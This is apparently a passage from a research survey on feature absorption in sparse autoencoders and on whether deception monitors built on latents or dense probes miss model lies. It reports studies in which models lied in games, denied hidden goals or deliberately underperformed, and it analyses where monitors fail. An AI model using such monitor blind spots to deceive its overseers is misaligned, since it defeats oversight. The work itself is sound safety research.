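The method also stops working after layer 17. By about layer 18, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect. A rate of zero in those layers would not show that absorption had stopped, and Chanin and colleagues believe it continues there.

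### A score that needs no ablation

*SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $\hat{w}$ be the dense probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A latent that fires at strength $f_i$ and writes the unit direction $d_i$ contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat{w})$ along it. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents, and $A$ the total from other latents that contribute positively. If the probe classifies a word correctly and $M$ is smaller than the activation's own projection $a \cdot \hat{w}$, the word scores

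$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and otherwise it scores zero. The absorption score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. (The charts in *SAEBench* show one minus this score, so that higher is better.)

The new score includes the soft and shared cases that the original rate leaves out. Manual inspection had shown that these cases were common and made up most of the absorption in some SAEs. The toy input on which the parent latent fired at only 0.22 would score about 0.78, but the original rate would not count it.

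However, this score is less closely related to recall. An average of 0.20 could come from main latents that are silent on a fifth of the words, or from main latents that fire on every word but supply only 80 percent of the direction. A monitor that flags any firing would miss a fifth of its cases in the first situation and none in the second.

The score also depends on the settings. *SAEBench* sets the minimum similarity to −1 and the minimum share of the projection to 0, and allows as many absorbing latents as the dictionary contains. There is effectively no threshold, so any latent that points even slightly toward the probe direction adds to the score. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a new SAE design, describes the same evaluation with a minimum similarity of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4. The table applies the three rules to invented words and gives contributions as shares of the activation's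 projection.

| Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Does a main latent fire? | Original rate | *SAEBench* settings | *AbsTopK* settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (one dominant latent) | No | Absorbed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | Yes | Not absorbed | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | Not absorbed | 0.30 | 0 |

*Tree SAE* also uses the first-letter task, but adds a rule that a latent represents a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Absorption figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match. *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that the evaluation also reports how well the best single latent identifies each letter. That number is more useful than the absorption figure to someone building a monitor.

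The trends agree with the earlier ones. Across more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in one nested design. It was also worse at the largest widths in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs have up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These tests included layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where the ablation method could not measure absorption.

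A higher L0 reduced absorption, but Chanin and colleagues had found that first-letter latents lose precision as L0 rises. A monitor built on a higher-L0 autoencoder would therefore miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

The patterns were substantially different on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. *SAEBench*'s explanation is that a model of that size probably represents spelling only weakly. If so, an absorption score reflects the model as well as the SAE, and a low score may only mean there was little to absorb.

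### How much noise is in the benchmarks?

Researchers use these scores to decide which SAE designs are better, which raises the question of how large a difference has to be before it means anything. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the other tests in the suite. He ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so that any spread in the scores had to come from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about

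$$3.93\,s$$

before the gap is significant at the 95 percent level. For sparse probing with one latent, $s$ was 0.009 and the required difference 0.035. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five needed only 0.004.

A test can give repeatable scores and still not distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each with three seeds, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. The audit also used synthetic data with known features, where a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on a test of how well an SAE can remove an unwanted correlation.

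This audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality, so its noise is unknown. The score may be noisy because it starts by choosing main latents with sparse probing, and a different choice for one letter would change the result for every word starting with that letter. It also uses only one task, whereas Chanin attributes the reliability of the best test partly to its many datasets. However, first-letter labels contain no errors, which should reduce the noise. *SAEBench* reports margins of 30 to 40 percent between nested and other designs on its clearest tests, including absorption. Gaps that large are probably real, but a small gap between two similar SAEs, each trained and scored once, is weak evidence that one absorbs less.

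### Does spelling tell us about meaning?

The argument for absorption doesn't depend on letters, so there is good reason to expect some absorption among semantic categories too. How much is unclear, and spelling differs from deception in ways that probably make absorption more likely in spelling.

The deception hierarchy may be less strict than the spelling one. "Short" always starts with S, but a model may represent some fabrications without representing deception, for example when it treats them as fiction. In the toy model, a few such exceptions weakened absorption without removing it.

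Relative strength may matter more, since a broad latent stops firing when the parent feature is weak compared with the child. In the earlier two-feature example, where both are equally strong, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the probe is an imperfect stand-in for the feature (even latent 6510 reaches only about 0.6), but they suggest that the first letter is a small part of how the model represents "short". Deception could be a large part of how the model represents a fabrication. If so, a "deception" latent would tend to fire more weakly on fabrications rather than not at all, and a low threshold could still catch them.

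Single words also recur constantly in the training text, so an SAE is likely to give them their own latents. It may not do so for each type of deception, and a child concept without a latent can't absorb anything. Absorption rates from the spelling task are therefore a poor estimate of the rates for deception and, if anything, are likely to be too high.

### Searching without labels

The first-letter method needs labelled examples for each category. With a method that didn't need labels, researchers could check every latent in a dictionary for absorption.

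Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption in latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, since an absorbed parent latent has encoder direction $p - c$ but decoder direction $p$. They add that this mismatch can have other causes.

Another approach would be to search for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects. Suppose "short" has absorbed "starts with S". The two latents never fire on the same token, but both write the "starts with S" direction, so ablating either one should affect some of the same latents in an SAE at a later layer. This fails if the later SAE has absorbed the same features in the same way, because the two latents will then appear to have nothing in common.

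Researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B with pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs, using about a million prompts to find latents that never fired together. The similarity scores did not separate absorbed pairs from the rest, as the researchers had hoped. Pairs that looked like absorption turned up at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together when someone wrote a suitable text. Pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" are also a problem, because they have similar effects and can never fire on the same token, but neither is a case of the other. A language model might help by writing texts that should contain both concepts, such as a text with the word "elephant" to test a latent for words that start with E and one for elephants and their relatives.

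Other methods address part of the problem. The sensitivity test by Tian, Tian and Hu needs no labelled dataset, but it does not identify what fires in place of a silent latent. The geometric study by Zhang and colleagues compares the sets of inputs that activate latents with human-labelled sets, so it needs labels but no probe.

### Measurements on families of concepts

The closest thing to a semantic measurement comes from *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), which measured absorption for families of concepts in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The paper tested a design in which each unit writes several directions instead of one. This design showed less absorption on these families than ordinary SAEs with the same budget, but it reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to absorb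 features outside spelling, at least by this measure. However, the comparison was between designs, and it does not establish how much recall a broad latent loses.

Their work also shows that a latent for a semantic category can miss cases for a different reason. In the model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs at least two dimensions, but a latent writes only one direction. Suppose a feature occupies $d$ dimensions and an SAE may use at most $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for activations of length $t$, the dictionary needs at least

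$$C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a two-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. If the SAE may use two latents at a time, two directions are enough.

The months in Mistral-7B are spread across many SAE latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months, and the 12 most important for representing the months accounted for only 28 percent of the activity in that set. A monitor that reads one "month" latent would probably miss many months, even without absorption. The first-letter test avoids this complication by starting from a single probe direction for each letter.

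Months are also like first letters in that a single token is enough to tell whether a case belongs to the category. This matters for monitoring because whether a reply is deceptive can depend on the whole reply and on what information the model has, and there seems to be no published absorption rate for a category of that kind.

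## Do deception detectors miss cases because of absorption?

Nobody has published an absorption rate for deception, so the evidence has to come from how deception detectors fail. A monitor that uses a "deception" latent could miss cases through absorption, where a narrower latent fires instead of the broad one. This can't happen in a dense probe, which has no sparsity penalty and no narrower latents, so if dense probes also miss many lies, absorption can't be the whole explanation.

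### "Deception" latents that stay silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested latents in Secret Agenda, a game they adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. One player secretly leads the Fascists and wins if elected president. The model under test gets an invented transcript of five rounds, learns that it is the Fascist leader, and has to give a speech before the sixth vote. Two players have just asked which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model may win by lying when an honest answer would probably lose the game.

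All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence of how often models lie on their own, because the prompt told them to play ruthlessly to win and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. But the game does produce clear lies for testing latents.

The researchers searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", then checked whether the matching latents fired when Gemma 2 lied. Four did not fire in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only latent 5665, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. The paper gives no firing rates, so the recall of these latents is unknown.

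Absorption could produce this pattern. Latent 5665 would be the counterpart of the "short" latent, firing in place of the broad latent and writing the deception direction itself. But it may also have fired because the player has a secret role, and it would then fire on honest speeches too. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for absorption, and they suspect that the labels are wrong. Their explanation is plausible because a latent labeled from news stories about false claims might not fire when a model lies in a game.

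### Latents that respond to talk about deception

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests individual latents using a second game, in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being caught. Language models played the game given only the rules, with no examples of deceptive play. The researchers picked the latents that differed most between answers to factual questions under the instructions "pretend you're honest" and "pretend you're dishonest". They then measured how well each latent separated impostors from crewmates.

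| Label of the latent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

These figures put a limit on how many cases a latent can have missed. Suppose a latent fires on a share $R$ of the impostor examples. All the examples on which it is silent tie at zero, and a tie counts as half in AUROC. Even if the latent never fires on a crewmate, its AUROC is at most

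$$R + \frac{1 - R}{2} = \frac{1 + R}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \ge 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 .$$

The "acts of deception" latent must therefore have fired on at least 70 percent of the impostor examples. Absorption could have stopped it from firing on at most 30 percent. A miss rate that high would matter for a monitor, but it is far below the near-total failure to fire in Secret Agenda.

The last latent in the table had an AUROC of 0.182, meaning it fired more for crewmates than for impostors. By the same formula, it fired on at least 64 percent of the crewmate examples. Absorption can't explain this, because an absorbed latent stops firing on some true cases but doesn't start firing on false ones, so its AUROC should not fall below 0.5. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the latent responds to analyzing deception rather than to deceiving. This fits how crewmates play, since they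 spend much of the game working out who is lying.

This test sorted examples by role rather than by whether a statement was a lie, and impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. A latent could therefore score well by detecting that the model has the impostor's role, without detecting lies.

Choosing latents by their behaviour seems to work better than choosing them by label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selected the two latents in each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. These latents were highly active under one instruction and barely active under the other. However, they may only detect the instruction, since it also differs between the prompts. DeLeeuw and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing replies in which a model agreed to insider trading with replies in which it refused. The latents that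 differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", so they may detect the content of a trade rather than dishonesty about it.

### What steering adds

Researchers can also steer a model by setting a latent to a chosen strength while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Their work made such latents look promising for detecting and correcting deception.

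Later attempts to stop lies this way mostly failed. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 latents in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its role even with deception latents at their minimum. The same method stopped it from mentioning bananas. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered the same model, small amounts of steering changed nothing and larger amounts made it hallucinate.

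Absorption would explain part of this, because turning down a "deception" latent that is already inactive changes nothing. But absorption leaves the latent's decoder direction intact, so turning it up should still push the model toward deception. On prompts where the model would otherwise have been honest, DeLeeuw and colleagues found only one latent that made it lie when turned up, labelled "people falling for deception or trickery". This is slight evidence that the labels are wrong.

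A latent's failure at steering is only weak evidence that it is a poor detector, because the best direction for steering may not be the best one for detection. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that, in Llama 3.1 70B, directions taken from the last token of the prompt steered the model best, but probes that read the same token barely detected spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60).

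### Dense probes for sixteen types of deception

Dense probes have missed many lies too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained its probes on pairs of instructions. In the default pair, one system prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. Both come with the same forced reply, such as "The blue whale is the...", which stops before the statement becomes true or false. Because the replies are identical, the probe can't rely on their content and has to use the activations to distinguish the two conditions.

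The researchers then wrote more specific pairs for sixteen types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy by Druckman and Bjork. They compared the resulting probes' scores on the same test examples and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together.

| Types whose probes behave alike, with what the dishonest prompt asks for | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| White lie (spare feelings), exaggeration (embellish), evasion (deflect), trick (answer about something else), forgery (invent details), false alarm (invent problems) | 0.85 |
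| Bluff (sound certain when unsure), concealment (omit context), impersonation (claim undue authority), pressure dishonesty (give the convenient answer), partial truth (omit important details), overt lie (state the opposite) | 0.53 |
| Backstab (say what the listener wants to hear), hoax (present made-up things as real), pretense (claim knowledge one lacks) | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit (invent sources) | Alone |

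Sixteen human categories thus reduce to about four groups, which don't follow the meanings of the words very closely. The probes for inventing details and inventing sources behave differently, even though the two categories sound similar. The probe for omitting details is in the same group as the probe for stating the opposite of the truth.

On ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, the default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Using whichever type-specific probe scored highest on each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain came on questions that pressured the model to lie about known facts, where the default probe scored 0.374 and the probe for pressure dishonesty scored 0.697.

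The 0.797 overestimates what a monitor could achieve, because the researchers chose the best probes using the same data they scored them on. Suppose a dataset has 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, and sixteen probes that can't distinguish them. Each probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so if the probes were independent, the best would reach about 0.57 by luck. Real probes overlap, so the inflation is probably smaller.

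Luck doesn't explain everything, however. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45 percent of trials, against about 6 percent by chance. They also generated new test sets for each type. On these, the matching probe beat the default probe for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the top three for only 8. Many of the other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that several types share part of the signal.

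Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in almost every dataset, although some of that information may be quirks of the dataset. The default probe misses cases even though this information is available, and it doesn't use an SAE, so absorption cannot be the cause.

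### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

The three types of deception in the running example have a more direct test. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, either from one type or from all three, and tested them on four other sets:

- In the convincing game, a model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret set, a model that knows the user's gender denies knowing it.
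- In the harmful choice set, a model gives an answer that contradicts its earlier belief on a multiple-choice question about biological or cyber weapons.
- In the harmful knowledge set, a model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

In Mistral Small 3.1, the best type of training example depended on the test set and the layer. In an early layer, exaggerations were best for the convincing game, fabrications for harmful choices and omissions for harmful knowledge. In a later layer, fabrications were best for the convincing game and omissions for both harmful sets. A mixture of all three types was never the best. This suggests that deception does not all share one strong direction, because if it did, the type of example should matter little and mixing the types should help.

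On the harmful knowledge set, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.13 in the later layer, meaning it ranked the lie as more honest than the truth in about 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model represents fabrication and denial of knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect something like confident, detailed claims, so a false "I don't know how to do that" looked honest. The researchers also list the gap between the training data and the test sets as a likely contributor.

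They also ran a comparison that bears directly on absorption, training one set of probes on Gemma 2 27B's activations and another on all 131,072 latents of an SAE at the same layer. The table gives the results for logistic probes trained on all three types.

| Test set | AUROC, activations | AUROC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
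| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Harmful choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harmful knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The SAE makes little difference to AUROC, and both versions are close to chance or worse on three of the four sets. Whatever prevents a DolusChat probe from detecting these lies is already in the activations.

Absorption could explain some of the drop in recall when a probe uses latents instead of dense activations. A probe on latents can only learn from latents that were active in its training data. If a narrow latent absorbs the deception direction in gender secrets and never fires on DolusChat, the probe gives it no weight and misses those cases, while a dense probe could still detect them. Recall fell from 0.22 to 0.11 on gender secrets and from 0.32 to 0.13 on harmful knowledge. But a shift in the scores relative to the fixed threshold of 0.5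 could also have lowered recall, and another probe design had higher recall on harmful knowledge with latents. The AUROCs are so low that these differences in recall are weak evidence for any explanation.

### Deception without an instruction

Researchers train most probes on models they have told to lie, but a monitor has to catch lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares these two kinds of deception. Each prompt gives Llama 3.1 70B a scenario and states the truth. It then either instructs the model to fabricate or omit something, or only gives it an incentive to do so.

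The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of around 0.01, so the two are related, but each also has a large component that the other lacks. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918.

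A stricter test also measured whether the probes identified the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. Some of the errors may be confusions between fabrication and omission, which would not matter for a monitor of deception in general. The study covers one model, which produced few spontaneous fabrications, so the fabrication figure is less certain than the omission figure.

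### Can one probe catch many kinds of lie?

*Telling FIBS* provides the strongest evidence that lies do have something in common. Its probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, compared with the 1,000 examples that Moustafa and colleagues used. They reached AUROCs of about 0.98 in simulated tasks where an agent secretly pursued a second goal. On the larger models, simple linear probes usually came within 0.05 of the most complex design. Accuracy kept improving with more data, so narrow training sets probably explain some of the earlier failures to generalise.

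The most convincing test used two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal. One had learned that goal in training and was lying, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe that detected only the topic of deception could not have done that, because both sets were on the same topic.

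However, researchers usually apply these probes after the model has lied. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", force the model to answer "Yes" and then "No", and take the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. This turns different kinds of deception into one kind, a false answer to a question about honesty. So the method's success doesn't show that fabrications and exaggerations share a direction while the model is writing them. The study also excludes statements that are misleading but true, which leaves the question open for many omissions.

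Even a high AUROC can go with low recall. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, which is deliberately vague wording. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 57 percent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and 19 percent at a rate of 1 percent. For all three types together, the AUROC was 0.943 and the recall 36 percent at the 2 percent rate. The broader category was harder to catch, again with no SAE involved. (The probes read GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed text from Gemini, so they may miss signals that only the model telling the lie would have.)

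### Some misses may not be lies

A detector can also get a low score because the test labels are wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Many tests use models trained to say something false. Such a model may believe the statement, or it may have learned the reply as a reflex. In seven families of these models, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models believed their statements were false.

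They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief while their answers deny it. When prompts told the original models to lie, detectors that read activations or output probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance, despite the better labels. The researchers also found a calibration error in an influential earlier study of deception probes. Correcting it lowered the probes' recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate from at least 96 percent to 73 percent.

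*Telling FIBS* later tested its own probes on seven of these trained models and an eighth that its researchers had made, and reached AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight. One exception was a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The probe separated the model's lies from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Without the example, the model may not have represented its denial as false, so there may have been no lie for the probe to detect.

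### The most likely causes

Most of the known misses can be explained without absorption. Dense probes fail in similar ways, and the best-supported explanations are narrow training data, differences between types of deception, strict thresholds and doubtful labels. These problems also affect monitors that use latents, and absorption could add to them.

Wrong labels are a more likely explanation than absorption for the silent latents in Secret Agenda. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found latents with similar labels that behaved in opposite ways, which absorption can't explain. But no published study appears to have measured absorption in a deception latent, so absorption could account for none of the misses or a substantial share of them.

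### A test that would separate the causes

The test can follow the first-letter task, but deception needs some extra steps, because nobody knows in advance that the broad direction exists.

1. Collect honest and deceptive replies of several types, and check that the model knows the truth in each case. Include honest replies about deception, so that a detector for the topic fails.
2. Leave out one type, such as omissions, and train a dense probe on the others. Test it on the omissions at a fixed false-positive rate. If it catches them, the types have a direction in common, which the next steps call $w$.
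3. Choose the main latents by how well they separate honest from deceptive replies, and ignore their labels. Count a latent as silent only if it fires on no token of the reply.
4. On the omissions that the probe catches and the main latents miss, find out what supplies the direction $w$.
5. Ablate the latent that supplies most of it, then repeat the ablation with only its component along $w$ removed.

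Step 4 is a matter of adding up contributions. With $f_i$ for the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ for its decoder direction and $e$ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild,

$$a \cdot w = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + \sum_{j \in \text{other}} f_j\,(d_j \cdot w) + b_{\text{dec}} \cdot w + e \cdot w .$$

The third term is the same for every input. When the main latents are inactive, the first sum is zero. Under absorption, a narrow latent in the second sum supplies the missing contribution. If $e \cdot w$ supplies it instead, the SAE has lost the information, so no latent can recover it.

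Step 5 needs an output that depends on deception, as the spelling task had the correct letter. One option is to ask the model afterwards whether it responded truthfully, and measure

$$m = \log P(\text{No}) - \log P(\text{Yes}) .$$

*Telling FIBS* uses $m$ as a baseline detector. Across the paper's eight trained models, $m$ had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe design, so it carries information about lies in at least some models. If ablating the narrow latent during the reply lowers $m$ much more than ablating other latents of similar strength, the model uses that latent's output.

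The results would point to different causes:

| Dense probe trained without omissions | Latents on the omissions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Catches them | The main latents fire, but the one labelled "deception" does not | Wrong label |
| Catches them | The main latents are silent, and a narrower one supplies $w$ and matters under ablation | Absorption |
| Catches them | No latent supplies $w$ | Loss in the SAE's reconstruction |
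| Misses them, but a probe trained on omissions works | Separate latents may fire for omissions | No common signature, or a first probe that learned quirks of its data |
| Misses them, and so does a probe trained on omissions | Uninformative | No readable signal, or replies that are not lies |

In the earlier invented example, a "deception" latent missed all 30 omissions. Suppose a probe trained on fabrications and exaggerations catches 24 of them. On 15 of those 24, a latent for leaving things out supplies the direction and passes the ablation test, so absorption would explain 15 of the 30 misses. The other nine that the probe caught would need a different explanation, and the six it missed would not be evidence for or against absorption.

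DolusChat and Gemma Scope already provide much of the material for such a test. Latent 5665 would be a good first candidate because it fired on the lies in Secret Agenda, while the "deception" latents mostly did not.

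## What do concept lattices show about absorption?

Testing for absorption in a "deception" latent requires knowing which latents fall under it, and labels are an unreliable way to identify them. Formal concept analysis is another way. Rudolf Wille introduced this branch of mathematics in 1981. It derives a hierarchy of concepts from a table of which objects have which properties. For an SAE, the table records which latents fire on which inputs.

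### A lattice of four replies

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a company's accounts, and the assistant could answer with a fabrication, an omission, an exaggeration or an honest report. In this invented example, five latents fire on the replies as follows:

| Reply | "accounts" | "deception" | "fabrication" | "omission" | "exaggeration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | × | × | × | | |
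| Omission | × | × | | × | |
| Exaggeration | × | × | | | × |
| Honest report | × | | | | |

Mathematicians call such a table a formal context and write it $(G, M, I)$. Here $G$ is the set of objects (the replies), $M$ is the set of attributes (the latents), and $I$ records which object has which attribute. For a set of replies $A$, let $A'$ be the latents that fire on every reply in it. For a set of latents $B$, let $B'$ be the replies on which all of those latents fire. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with

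$$A' = B \quad \text{and} \quad B' = A .$$

$A$ is the concept's extent and $B$ is its intent. Kent (2018), in *Conceptual Knowledge Markup Language*, describes a formal concept as a maximal rectangle of 1s in the table, once the rows and columns are suitably ordered. The three deceptive replies and the latents "accounts" and "deception" form such a rectangle, since adding any other row or column would include at least one 0.

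The set containing only the fabrication and the omission is not an extent, because the two latents that fire on both also fire on the exaggeration. To find the closure $A''$ of a set of replies $A$, we take the latents that fire on every reply in $A$, then collect every reply on which all those latents fire. The closure is the smallest extent that contains $A$. The closure of the fabrication and the omission is therefore the set of all three deceptive replies.

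One concept lies below another if its extent is contained in the other's. Under this order the concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a smallest concept above both, called their join, and a largest concept below both, called their meet. In this lattice, the join of the concepts for fabrication and omission is the concept for deception, as a monitor's designer would expect from its label.

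### Deleting one mark

Now let the "fabrication" latent absorb the deception direction, so that "deception" no longer fires on the fabrication. One cross disappears from the table, and the lattice changes:

| Extent before | Intent before | Extent after | Intent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four replies | accounts | All four replies | accounts |
| Fabrication, omission, exaggeration | accounts, deception | Omission, exaggeration | accounts, deception |
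| Fabrication | accounts, deception, fabrication | Fabrication | accounts, fabrication |
| Omission | accounts, deception, omission | Omission | accounts, deception, omission |
| Exaggeration | accounts, deception, exaggeration | Exaggeration | accounts, deception, exaggeration |
| None | all five latents | None | all five latents |

An implication between latents holds if every reply that activates the first also activates the second. Before the change, "deception" fired on the one reply that activated "fabrication", so "fabrication implies deception" was true. It is now false because the two latents have no reply in common. Their extents are incomparable, meaning neither contains the other.

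The closure of the fabrication and the omission has also grown. The only latent that still fires on both is "accounts", which fires on all four replies, so the smallest region that contains both kinds of deception includes the honest report.

But a monitor isn't limited to extents, so it could flag a reply when either "deception" or "fabrication" fires. This would catch all three deceptive replies without flagging the honest one. The difficulty is knowing which latent to add, because "fabrication" now sits under "accounts" in the lattice and nothing connects it to "deception".

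### From monkey neurons to neural networks

Researchers applied lattices of this kind to brains long before they applied them to SAEs. In *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008), Endres and Földiák treated images as objects and neurons as attributes. They first generated random codes for ten neurons responding to ten stimuli. When each stimulus activated one neuron, no concept lay above any other, apart from the top and bottom concepts that every lattice has. The lattice had many more concepts and much longer chains when each stimulus activated five neurons.

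Absorption is most extreme in the sparsest code, where only one latent can fire on each of the four replies. "Fabrication" and "deception" could then never fire together, so no hierarchy between them could appear in the firing pattern.

Endres and Földiák then analysed recordings from a part of a macaque's visual cortex that responds to faces. One lattice covered 364 images and 13 cells. Its broadest face concepts, which introduced human and cartoon faces, had intents of three cells. Some concepts further down mostly introduced a single monkey's face and had intents of up to seven cells. In a second lattice, one concept lay below both "face" concepts and concepts for roundish things. A tree can't represent this, because each node in a tree has only one parent. Endres and Földiák consider not forcing data into a tree an advantage of their method.

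*An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2010), a longer version of the study, describes the duality behind these results, in which a more general class corresponds to a smaller set of active neurons. Priss later observed in *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis* that the neurons in these lattices seem to respond to a core group of stimuli, such as faces, and to some others outside it. She also cautioned that the lattice is only a model and that nobody is suggesting the brain computes one.

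*Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) is an early framework that applies the same mathematics to artificial networks. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) extends it to relations among three things instead of two. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) uses levels of a lattice to supervise a network's middle layers during training. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that a language model's representations form a lattice, which is a separate question from what an SAE does with them.

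### The same rule for a whole SAE

The geometric study by Zhang and colleagues, which is a separate work from *HiPACE*, applies the method to SAEs. Inputs are the objects and latents the attributes. Let $f(A)$ be the set of latents that fire on every input in $A$, and $g(M)$ the region of inputs on which every latent in $M$ fires. Then

$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A) .$$

This is called a Galois connection. Both sides hold exactly when every latent in $M$ fires on every input in $A$. So adding inputs can never increase the number of latents they share, and requiring more latents to fire can never enlarge the region. Since fabrication is a kind of deception, any latent that fires on all deception also fires on all fabrication.

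Absorption doesn't violate this rule. A latent that doesn't fire on fabrications is not one of the latents that fire on all deception, whatever its label. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat absorption as a mismatch between a latent's label and the cases it fires on. They suggest checking each latent with a broad label against the narrower categories it should cover, and flagging the implications that fail.

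### Letters and their latents

The main experiment uses the first-letter task from *A is for Absorption* on 168,964 tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary. It tests 36 SAEs from the *SAEBench* collection, all trained on activations from layer 12. Half are ReLU and half are Top-K. Both types come in three sizes, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and each size has six levels of sparsity. A dense probe at the same layer predicts the first letter correctly for 95.8 percent of tokens, so the layer's activations contain this information.

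To find a letter in the lattice, Zhang and colleagues consider the latents that fire on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens and choose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. They call the set of tokens it fires on the letter's node. If no latent qualifies, or the chosen one fires on more than half of the vocabulary, the letter has no node.

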